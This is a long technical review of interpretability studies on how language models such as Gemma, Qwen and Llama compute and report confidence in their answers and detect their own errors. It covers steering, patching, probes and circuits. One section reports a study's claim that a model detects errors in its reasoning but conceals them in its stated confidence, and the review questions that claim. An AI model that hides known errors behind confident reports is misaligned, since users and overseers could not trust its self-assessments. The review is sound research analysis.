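Gemma first answered several thousand TriviaQA questions and got 77.4% of them right. The researchers then showed it each question again with its own answer. They asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without writing any reasoning. The main parts of the prompt come in this order:

question → colon after "Answer" (answer-start position) → answer → newline (post-answer position) → instructions → final colon (rating position)

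The instructions are more than a hundred tokens long. Each confidence class begins with a different token, so the first token the model writes identifies the class. The team converted each class to its midpoint, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) counts as 0.85.

Because the prompt supplies the answer, a shift in the rating can't be caused by the model giving a different answer. The newline comes before the request for a rating, so the model's state at that token can't depend on the request.

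Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma's internal state at the newline is exactly what it would be if the model had just written the answer. That is true only if all the preceding text is the same, but their prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer. Such an opening often precedes a request to check the answer. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma prepares a confidence signal before the request, but they are weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary conversation.

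### Changing the rating before the request

The researchers began with steering. They took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the vector to 3% of the length of the residual stream, then multiplied it by 2 or 5. The scaled vectors were far smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues.

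They then added or subtracted the vector on 200 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones. The average rating without steering was 0.55.

| Position | Effect of steering on the rating |
|---|---|
| First answer token | None |
| Last answer token | Clear |
| Post-answer position | Clear, strongest in layers 21–25 |
| Token after the post-answer position (control) | None |
| An earlier colon within the instructions (control) | None |
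| Rating position | Clear, strongest in layers 30–35 |

In Gemma, which has 62 layers, the effect at the newline after the answer peaks at a much earlier layer than the effect at the rating position. We would expect this order if the network forms a confidence estimate at the newline and retrieves it later.

Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the team expected steering at the newline to have no effect, because no confidence signal would exist there yet. That prediction is a little too strong. A calculation at the rating position would need inputs, such as how familiar the answer looks, and a vector that altered one of them at the newline would also change the rating. Steering shows that something the rating depends on is present before the request, but it could be an input to that calculation rather than a confidence signal.

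To check that steering had not produced unnatural states, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered states, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the weaker setting, the similarity at the newline was 0.999, within the range they found between ordinary questions (0.998 to 1.000). At the stronger setting, it was 0.992 to 0.994, outside that range, although they describe all their interventions as within it. The state at the control token moved about as far without changing the rating, which is better evidence against general disruption.

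The team used activation patching to test whether the state at the newline is enough to produce a high rating. They replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from 100 other questions, which made the answer unreadable. On 200 questions where Gemma had given a high confidence rating, the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original state at layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's state recovered nothing (−1.4%).

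Restoring the rating position brought back almost all of the confidence, but only after layer 30. This is weak evidence about where the estimate comes from, because the final state at that position directly determines the rating. The partial recovery at the newline is more informative, because the unreadable answer still affected every other position and layer.

In the ablation test, the researchers replaced the state at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the rating position did so after layer 30, and ablating the control token had no effect. The network evidently uses the state at the newline but can partly do without it, at least when only one layer is ablated.

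Neither test shows that the useful part of this state is confidence rather than the content of the answer, so the team copied states between unrelated questions. They copied states from high-confidence and low-confidence questions into the same 400 high-confidence questions, then did the same with a set of low-confidence questions. The copied state moved the rating toward that of the question it came from, lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings, and both peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the control token had no such effect.

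Some part of the state therefore has the same effect on the rating whatever the question is about. The swaps don't show that this part is a judgement of the particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues matched the questions for length but not for subject or difficulty, so a signal for an easy topic or a record of past accuracy would transfer in the same way.

### Which tokens read the answer

To follow the signal from one position to another, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens. Setting an attention weight to zero stops a head from carrying information between those two tokens, while the rest of the network runs as normal. They used both the original prompt and a much shorter one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. With the short prompt, they blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time and ran 500 questions. The short prompt's ratings were about as informative as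 the long prompt's, with an AUROC of 0.68.

The table gives the approximate share of ratings that changed. A dash marks combinations for which they give no figure.

| Blocked attention | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rating position to the control token | 10% | 10% |
| Rating position to question and answer | 10% | 10% |
| Rating position to post-answer position | 21% | No effect |
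| Post-answer position to answer tokens | 20% | – |
| All later tokens to post-answer position | – | 20% |
| All later tokens to last answer token | – | 50% |
| The same, but post-answer position can still read it | – | 20% |
| All later tokens to all answer tokens | – | 70% |
| The same, but post-answer position can still read them | – | 40% |

In the short prompt, cutting the rating position off from the question and answer made no more difference than the control. Cutting it off from the newline doubled the number of changed ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. Cutting the newline off from the answer had a similar effect in layers 22–28. Information about confidence thus appears to go from the answer to the newline and then, several layers later, to the rating position. The effects are modest, since about four in five ratings stayed the same even at the peak.

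With the long prompt, the team blocked the central link, attention from the rating position to the newline, and the ratings did not change beyond the control level. The team's explanation is that the instructions provide many indirect routes, because a token in the instructions can attend to the newline and the rating position can then attend to that token. Blocking every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings, which supports this explanation.

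The same detours weaken the case against confidence being computed on request. The instruction tokens come after the answer, so the model can also attend to the answer from their positions, and most of them come after the words that ask for a confidence class. When the newline was the only later position with access to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, four times the control rate, so the other tokens must normally contribute something. Some of that contribution could be an assessment of the answer that starts only after the request. The experiments make it unlikely that the model goes back to the question and answer at the rating position, but in a long prompt it could still do some of the assessment between the request and the rating. Kumaran and colleagues partly allow for this, since they regard cached retrieval as the main pathway but not necessarily the only one.

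### Interventions at the answer-start position

The experiment most relevant to whether answering and rating confidence share circuits targeted the model's internal state just before the answer starts. If the confidence rating is read directly from that state, changing the state should change the rating, even when the written answer is held constant.

Steering, patching and ablation at the answer-start position affected the rating no more than the same interventions at the control token. On the same questions, interventions at the newline had substantial effects. A linear probe on the answer-start state explained about 20% of the variance in the rating, compared with about 75% at the newline, so the state before the answer does contain some information related to the later rating.

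This is good evidence against the simplest direct readout, though the three interventions are not equally informative. In the patching test, the researchers damaged both the answer-start state and the answer tokens so that there would be something to restore. They then repaired only the answer-start state, leaving the answer unreadable. If a rating needs both the strength of the recall and the answer itself, repairing only one would have no effect.

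Steering and ablation avoid this problem because they leave the answer intact. But they act on one layer at a time, so later layers can partly rebuild a lost signal by attending to the question again. The same limitation applied at the newline, where the interventions did work, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The model also uses the state at the answer-start position to choose only one token. When it writes "Eastern gray squirrel", it chooses "gray" from the state at "Eastern" and "squirrel" from the state at "gray". Steering at the last answer token changed the rating, but steering at the first did not. The state at the last token determines whether the answer continues or stops.

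Kumaran and colleagues left the last answer token out of their later interventions because its state combines the content of the answer with any confidence the model has already stored, and they wanted a position where the two are easier to separate. This is reasonable, but it means they largely did not explore the token where answering and rating come closest together. The confidence signal may arise there, as the model finishes its answer, and then be copied to the newline.

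### What the stored signal contains

The team next asked whether the rating is a summary of token probabilities. For each answer they calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of its tokens: the mean, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. The lowest was the best single predictor and explained 10.1% of the variance in the ratings, while the mean explained 8.4%. All six together explained 10.0%, so they mostly contain the same information.

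Adding the state at the newline made the prediction much better. The researchers defined its unique contribution as

unique R² = R² with state and all six measures − R² with the six measures alone.

At layer 40, the state explained 38% of the variance beyond the 10% explained by token probabilities. The researchers conclude that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of the answer, consistent with second-order confidence.

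The comparison favours the state in some ways. It sets six numbers based on token probabilities against a vector of thousands, which can contain anything related to the rating. Token probabilities also couldn't be expected to explain 100% of the variance in the ratings, because the ratings are not very stable. When Gemma rated the same answers in two differently arranged prompts, the ratings correlated at only 0.63, so the earlier rating explains just 40% of the variance in the later one.

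Token log-probability is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. The model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, and the six measures include no information about rival answers. A signal that added up the probabilities of all the wordings, or compared the answer with its closest rival, could come directly from the process that selected the answer and still count here as "beyond log-probabilities".

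Average token log-probability separated Gemma's right and wrong answers better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Whatever information the stated confidence reflected beyond log-probability did not make it a better guide to correctness.

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the additional material might be how committed the model is to its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate prompt, each model then chose whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. In four models that answered without writing out any reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

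Kumaran then removed the part of each rating that a linear model could predict from the probability of the chosen option. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across models and datasets, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This suggests that the remainder reflects the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain more than it reflects further evidence that the answer is right. That fits poorly with a better-informed evaluation but is compatible with second-order confidence, which can be biased.

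The internal state shows the same split. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, a probe at the post-answer position predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, and Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern. Part of the gap in AUROC is expected, because the network itself produces the decision to abstain, while the truth of an answer depends on the world. The near-chance result for the remainder of the rating is harder to explain.

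In the follow-up, Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low option probability. In Gemma 3 27B, the model from the original study, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 32 at the post-answer position. The state after the answer thus varies in much the same way with the answer's probability and with the stated confidence. This complicates the original conclusion, because it suggests a closer link between stated confidence and the answer signal than the figure of 10% does.

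Two signals that tend to be correlated can produce similar vectors without having a common source. The tasks also differ, because the option probabilities on a multiple-choice question capture the competition between answers, while the token probabilities of a free-form answer do not. In Gemma 4 the similarity was lower, between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers that best predicted abstention. There, steering along the part of the confidence vector perpendicular to the probability vector still changed how often the model abstained, so at least some of the confidence signal affected abstention independently.

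### Other models and other questions

Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of the experiments in other settings. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results when it stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Qwen 2.5 7B also gave similar results, although steering had a weaker effect on it. In both cases, the effects at the newline again appeared in earlier layers than at the rating position.

The team also tested Gemma on math problems from the BigMath dataset, where it got 40.2% right, and on MMLU, where it got 76.8% right. Patching the newline restored confidence on both datasets. On MMLU, the swaps mainly raised low ratings and did less to lower high ones. The researchers think this may be because the model rated most of its answers highly.

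The exception was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Patching and swaps again pointed to the newline, but ablating the newline disrupted the ratings no more than ablating the control token did. Ablating the rating position had a large effect.

Probes suggested that the rating position could draw directly on the written reasoning when the newline was unavailable. Information about the eventual rating increased over the course of the reasoning, and the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline did. In Magistral, the state after the answer is therefore enough to shift a rating but is not needed to produce one.

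*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that patching the states at the digits of the stated confidence changed almost nothing, while patching random positions in the reasoning had a much larger effect. This is consistent with a model that computes its confidence as it reasons and only states it at the end. It is weak evidence on its own, because patching a step of the reasoning can disturb far more than confidence.

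The replications cover steering, patching, ablation and swaps after the answer. The null result at the answer-start position comes only from Gemma 3 27B, on trivia questions.

### The same components at a different position

Kumaran and colleagues describe the model's evaluation of its answer as "computationally distinct" from generating it. Their experiments support the claim that the two happen at different positions, but not that they use different components, since some of the attention heads in layers 22–28 that read the answer from the newline may also fetch the fact at the answer-start position. The team left identifying the heads that carry the confidence signal to later research.

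Researchers could test whether the two circuits share components by disabling individual attention heads at one position at a time. If the heads that most affect the first answer token when disabled at the answer-start position also most affect the confidence rating when disabled at the newline, the circuits share components.

Answering and rating may also share their early stages. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the end of the question, but not at the tokens of the name, where Teplica and colleagues found another cluster of important locations. The question tokens stayed intact, and none of the blocked routes ran from the question to the answer tokens, so information the model's early layers computed about *Sciurus carolinensis* could have reached both the answer and the confidence signal.

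The effects were only partial. Restoring one state recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, and blocking the route from the newline changed the rating in about 11 percentage points more cases than the control did. Partial effects are normal in a large network, where several routes often carry similar information, but most of the variation in the ratings could depend on parts of the process that the experiments did not isolate.

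### Two signals on either side of the answer

Teplica and colleagues measured confidence at a different point, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with their conclusion that largely the same components handle answers and uncertainty. The P(IK) probe measures confidence just before the answer, while the rating depends mainly on a state that forms just after it.

Both results can hold if the network contains two signals. One would form while the model selects its answer, possibly in the same circuit, and an outside classifier could use it to estimate whether the model will be right. The other would form after the answer is selected, possibly in a different circuit, and the model would use it when a user asks how sure it is.

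This reconciliation is an inference from comparing the studies, and neither team tested it. It fits the probe results at the answer-start position, where the state predicted only about 20% of the variance in the later rating. A P(IK) probe at that position could predict accuracy well and still predict the model's reported confidence poorly. However, the two studies used different models, which could partly explain why their results differ.

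To test the inference, researchers could train a P(IK) probe on Gemma 3 27B and steer along its direction at the answer-start position, keeping the written answer fixed. If the model has two signals, the probability of the first answer token may shift, but the confidence rating should not. They could then damage the early layers at the tokens of the name, again with the answer supplied. A fall in the rating would suggest that the later signal still depends on the first stage of recall, and that the model computes the answer and the stated confidence separately only after it has looked up the subject of the question.

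## Producing an answer and checking it

A user can ask a model how confident it is in its answer, or whether the answer is right, and can then ask for a better one. The model may check its answer by rerunning the computation that produced it, in which case it will tend to repeat its mistakes, or by using other circuits. Researchers have studied this with trivia, simple sums and longer mathematical solutions, and have found much evidence of separate circuits only for the sums.

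### Verdicts on trivia answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a second study led by Kumaran, tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma first gave a short answer and a confidence rating, without any reasoning. In a new prompt, the team showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, "Y" or "N". In a third prompt, they repeated the question, answer and verdict, and asked what Gemma believed the correct answer was. Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a difference between the first and second answers.

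Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had marked as correct. About a third of the replacements in each group were right. The format may explain part of the improvement, because the first prompt ruled out reasoning, while the second answers often included some, which gave the network more tokens to work out the right name.

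The team also had Gemma judge wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated field. On the same set of questions, it accepted 59% of its own errors. We would expect this higher rate if Gemma checks an answer by recalling the fact again and comparing, because a second recall would often produce the same mistake. But the comparison is uneven, because GPT-4o's answers covered all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma could answer, while Gemma's own errors came only from questions it had got wrong. Comparing both kinds of wrong answer on only the questions Gemma got wrong would show whether it favours its own answers or doesn't know the correct ones.

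### Does the verdict follow the answer's probability?

A first-order system should reject the wrong answers it produced with low probability and endorse the rest. The team tested this by using the average log-probability of the answer tokens to predict the verdict on wrong answers. This gave an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, while the stated confidence from the first prompt reached 0.74. (An appendix table gives 0.53 and 0.70, which leads to the same conclusion.) A linear probe at the post-answer position, where the earlier study had found a stored confidence signal, reached 0.96.

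These results count against the idea that the verdict simply follows average token probability. The team goes further and concludes that Gemma has a second-order system for confidence. But as in the earlier study, log-probability is a crude summary of the signal that produced the answer, and an average can hide a low probability on a single token.

The test also used log-probabilities only from the first prompt, while the verdict comes from a fresh run through the question and answer. In that run, the network processes the words "Your answer:" before it reaches the answer itself, and it could recall the fact again at that point. The probability it then gives to the supplied answer would more closely measure the answer signal available for the verdict.

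The better prediction from stated confidence does not show independence from the answer circuit either, because the rating and the verdict are two judgements of the same answer by the same network. If both depend on how familiar the answer looks, they would agree even if familiarity had also led the model to choose that answer. The probe is similarly limited because the team trained it to predict the verdict, not the truth. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The figure of 0.96 therefore measures how much of the verdict is already settled at the newline, not how well the network recognises its mistakes.

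### Predicting which corrections will succeed

The 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed provide better evidence of information beyond the verdict. The team tried to predict which of the new answers would be right. Log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The post-answer probe did better, but its AUROC of 0.61 is still weak.

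Predictions were better in some other settings. The AUROC was 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia and 0.86 for Gemma on MNLI, the task of classifying how two sentences are logically related. It was between 0.81 and 0.86 with GPT-4o's wrong answers, but Gemma itself had usually answered those questions correctly in the first prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which questions Gemma can answer, without detecting the error.

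In one control, a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.56. In another, a probe at an early question token added nothing to the behavioural measures. To control for the model's general knowledge of a question, the team added P(IK), here the share of sampled answers that were correct, to their baseline. The post-answer probe still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the second answer would be right from 0.915 to 0.934.

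This last control is of limited help because values above 0.9 are far too high to come from the 856 changed errors alone. They must include many right answers that Gemma kept. The result of 0.61 for the changed errors could still reflect how easy the question was. The team also points out that the verdict probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a P(IK) probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. But two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional residual stream are nearly always almost perpendicular.

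### Restoring and removing the verdict

For the causal experiments, the team measured how well Gemma told right answers from wrong ones with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, and Gemma's rates of 98% and 68% correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.6.

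The team used the earlier study's method to make the answer unreadable on 1,000 questions. This cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored one position at one layer at a time.

| Restored position | Best layer | d′ | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | About 100% |
| Post-answer position | 30 | 0.89 | About 74% |
| Token after the post-answer position | None | No improvement | None |
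| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | About 107% |

A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the post-answer position, but the network did not appear to use that information.

By contrast, ablating the newline by replacing its state with an average had no detectable effect on d′ at any layer. Ablating the last answer token at layer 22 reduced d′ to −0.21. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone left d′ at 0.82, but ablating both positions reduced it to 0.31. Information relevant to the verdict is therefore present at both positions, and the copy at the newline matters only when the other is damaged. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

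The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the last answer token, where the answer is hardest to separate from an evaluation of it. The team acknowledges that damaging this token may remove the answer, the evaluation or both. Restoring the newline raises a similar doubt, because the restored state could carry the answer itself to later layers, where the evaluation would then be computed. Swapping states between unrelated questions, as in the earlier study of confidence ratings, would help to settle this.

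None of these interventions affected the run in which Gemma produced its answer. Like the earlier experiments on confidence ratings, they therefore don't show whether the two tasks share components.

Making the answer unreadable lowered Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors remained without the answer. The team's likely explanation is that the question alone indicates how difficult it is. A model can then catch many errors by rejecting answers to hard questions, without checking the answers themselves.

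### Checking a sum without doing it

The clearest candidate for separate circuits comes from arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, a version of it specialised in mathematics, Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Each prompt contained a word problem and a short solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to classify the solution as valid or invalid. To create errors, the researchers changed one of the two 13s to another number between 10 and 19.

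They located the circuits with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates how much each connection between components affects the output. For each of eight problem templates, they added the most influential connections until the circuit reproduced the model's preference for "valid" or "invalid" almost exactly. Each circuit needed 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most were in the middle layers, at the final number of the solution.

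These circuits contain attention heads that compare digits, which requires no arithmetic. The team calls them consistency heads. Qwen 2.5 1.5B splits 13 into "1" and "3", and one of its heads in layer 12 attends strongly from a digit in the final answer to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two match. If the sum ends in 16 and the final answer is 13, attention is high for the first digit but not the second. Other heads attend more strongly to digits that differ.

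Models that rely on such a comparison should miss an error that occurs in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The table shows how often each model was right about both the faulty and the correct version of a problem.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
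| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The researchers then took the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads from prompts with an error in one place and inserted them into prompts with the same error in both places. Detection improved significantly in all four models. They used the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control. Because they also multiplied the patterns by more than three, the experiment shows that the consistency heads can control the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

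When the team tested the four models on the equations themselves, all of them predicted the right result every time, so they did not fail because the sums were too hard. The circuits for this calculation were mostly in higher layers, and linear probes could reliably decode the correct sum only there. Phi-3 Mini was the only model with much information about the sum in its middle layers. It also caught the most double errors, as we would expect if the check can use a sum that is computed early enough. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern.

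The check can't use the result of the calculation because the check happens in an earlier layer. An attention head in layer 12 can read only what earlier layers have written, and the sum doesn't form until layer 22. The network therefore matches the two 16s before it computes that 5 + 8 is 13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the information to an earlier layer. At the first digit of the written sum, the upper layers presumably contain the digit that should come next. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they added the layer 22 state from that position to layer 1 at the second digit, where the consistency heads could use it. Accuracy on double errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall markedly. The improvement was also large in the mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3 Mini, but smaller in Llama.

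This is strong evidence that the check does not normally use the computed sum. The evidence for two separate circuits is less complete. The paper measures how far the circuits for its two kinds of error overlap, but not how far either overlaps with the circuit for addition. The method also treats the same head at two token positions as two different parts of the network, so it would find little overlap between a calculation at the equals sign and a check at the final number, even if the same heads did both. The difference in layers is stronger evidence, because a head in layer 12 can't also be a head in layer 22. The paper does not report whether damaging the circuit for addition impairs checking, or the reverse.

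It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond these prompts, because the errors came from templates rather than from the models themselves, and every solution contained two numbers to compare. A trivia answer has no second copy in the prompt, so digit matching can't explain how Gemma rejects one. Gemma must use something it has learned about the subject, or at least about how hard the question is.

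Training a model to check answers may also make it better at producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions. They became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and sometimes better. The two abilities may therefore rely on a common capacity, but the evidence is indirect. The training changes the whole network, and a model that has learned to check may do more checking while it writes its solution.

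### Error signals in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can check earlier steps before it answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between a model's internal state and its stated confidence. A linear probe at the last token of Qwen2.5-3B's mathematical solutions separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's confidence ratings averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects its errors but conceals them.

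The ratings had an AUROC of 0.67, so they contain more information than is apparent from their averages. Small models also tend to give nearly every answer the highest rating. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that only 3% to 13% of numerical ratings were below the ceiling, with AUROC values between 0.53 and 0.68. When most ratings are at the top of the scale, right and wrong answers will have similar averages even if the model isn't concealing anything.

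The figure of 0.95 is the best result among the five models Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, a separate analysis of 89 solutions gave an AUROC of only 0.80 at the last token.

The probe may have succeeded partly by detecting unfinished solutions. The team limited solutions to 512 tokens in at least part of the study, and a probe at the last token could easily detect when the text broke off before an answer. Qwen2.5-72B got only 33% of the problems right, compared with 53% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability decided many of the labels. A classifier that read the full text might have revealed such a cue, but the researchers gave their text classifier only the first step, where it scored 0.59 and the probe scored 0.79.

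To control for difficulty, the team had the models solve 50 of the problems five times each and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B gave both right and wrong solutions to 18 problems, and the average error score was 0.48 for the wrong ones and 0.28 for the right ones, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. For Qwen2.5-14B, however, the scores were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.45.

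The most informative test used the probe to choose among several solutions to the same problem. With 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, picking the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. Yuan and colleagues present this as a failed attempt to correct errors with the signal, but it also casts doubt on the signal itself. At least one of the smaller model's 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems, so a probe that detected individual errors with an AUROC near 0.95 should have done much better.

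The team also tried to improve the reasoning by altering the internal states. These attempts failed, and the team concluded that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". In one experiment, blending in states from a correct solution reduced accuracy to zero. Such a destructive intervention is weak evidence about what any one signal does in the intact network.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text baseline. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were right. A classifier based on 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77 for the two models, so most of what the probe could predict was also predictable from the text.

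They also restarted wrong solutions from many intermediate points and let the model finish each one several times, to see whether the solution had been hopeless from the start, had become hopeless at a particular step, or could still have succeeded throughout. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of the solutions that became hopeless at one step, but only 47% of those that could still have succeeded. This does not look like step-by-step checking, which should be good at catching a fatal mistake. A probe with different training showed the reverse pattern, so the states contain information the first probe did not use. But no single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a simple rule based on the length of the solution.

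There is some evidence that a model's hidden states carry information about whether a particular attempt is correct, beyond how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. However, they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

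Even a signal that responds to a specific error may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replacing an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 but was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

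Most of the probe's ability to detect the replacement was already present after the first layer. If these models compute sums as late as the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the first layer is far too early for the network to have computed the correct result. The probe also worked on kinds of error absent from its training, so it did not depend on one telltale change. Still, the network may detect that a number looks out of place without calculating what it should be.

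## The circuits and directions behind the stated number

A probe can often predict a model's mistakes better than the model's stated confidence does, so the network may contain a usable estimate that its written rating doesn't fully reflect. Before a model can write "90", some of its components have to raise the logit of that token above the logits of "60" and "30". This last step could lose or distort the estimate.

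Two studies from 2026 examined how models produce a confidence rating, one by tracing the components that raise the rating and the other by comparing directions in the residual stream. Both teams conclude that stated confidence is largely detached from the information a model has about its own accuracy. This doesn't yet show that separate circuits produce the answer and the rating, and some of the measurements would look much the same if one circuit produced both.

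### Components that raise the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then, in a second step, gave its confidence as a number. The questions came from MMLU and from two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. The team kept only the wrong answers, to study why models express such high confidence in them.

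The search for a circuit required a single quantity that changes smoothly with the rating, so they used the gap between the logits of high ratings, such as 80 and 90, and those of low ones, such as 10 and 20. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the true one and measured how the gap changed. The true answer lowered the model's confidence on some questions, raised it on others, and made little difference on the rest. They used only the questions on which confidence fell to search for the circuit.

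The team located the circuit with EAP-IG, the fast approximation of activation patching that Li and Subramani also used. It scores each connection between components as

score = change in the connection's activation × average effect of that activation on the logit gap,

where the change is the difference between the two versions of the prompt, and the average covers a series of steps from one version to the other.

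The 3,000 highest-scoring connections make up less than 0.6% of the total, but removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the effect. The highest-ranked components were mostly MLP layers in the middle and late parts of the network, plus a few attention heads. These components acted at the rating position, and at least 80% of them were the same from one dataset to another. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of a fixed mechanism that pushes ratings up whatever the question is about.

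Their results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that the highest-ranked components may not be specific to confidence. On NQOpen, the top ten are the last ten of the model's 28 MLP layers. On PopQA, they are nine of those layers and one attention head. The last MLP layers help to determine whatever token a model writes next, and MLP layers also made up most of the components that served all six tasks in Li and Subramani's study. Such a list would be the same across datasets even if the layers did nothing special for confidence, because every dataset ends with the same request and an answer on the same numerical scale.

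The wording of the request affected the list. When the team asked Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence in three other ways, eight, seven and six of the original ten components stayed in the top ten. Some of the components that differed between the lists may therefore process a particular phrasing of the request.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

Confidence dropped after the true answer replaced the wrong one, perhaps because the circuit responds to the truth of the answer, to its wording or length, or just to the fact that it had changed. The team tested these possibilities in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA by placing other answers in the prompt. More negative numbers mean a larger fall in confidence.

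| Answer placed in the prompt | Average change in the logit gap | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the true answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer of the same type | −7.71 | 10 |
| Distractor of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whichever answer replaced the model's own. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit produces confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is true.

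This has implications for shared circuits that the team doesn't pursue. If a model has answered "Sydney" and gives a lower rating to both "Canberra" and "Melbourne", its rating follows its own preference among the answers. A separate evaluator that recognised the right answer would have rated "Canberra" higher. The rating can't simply be copied from the answer's strength at the answer-start position, because the state there is the same in all four conditions and the rating still changed. But the network could be recomputing its preference as it reads the answer in the prompt, perhaps with the same components that produced "Sydney".

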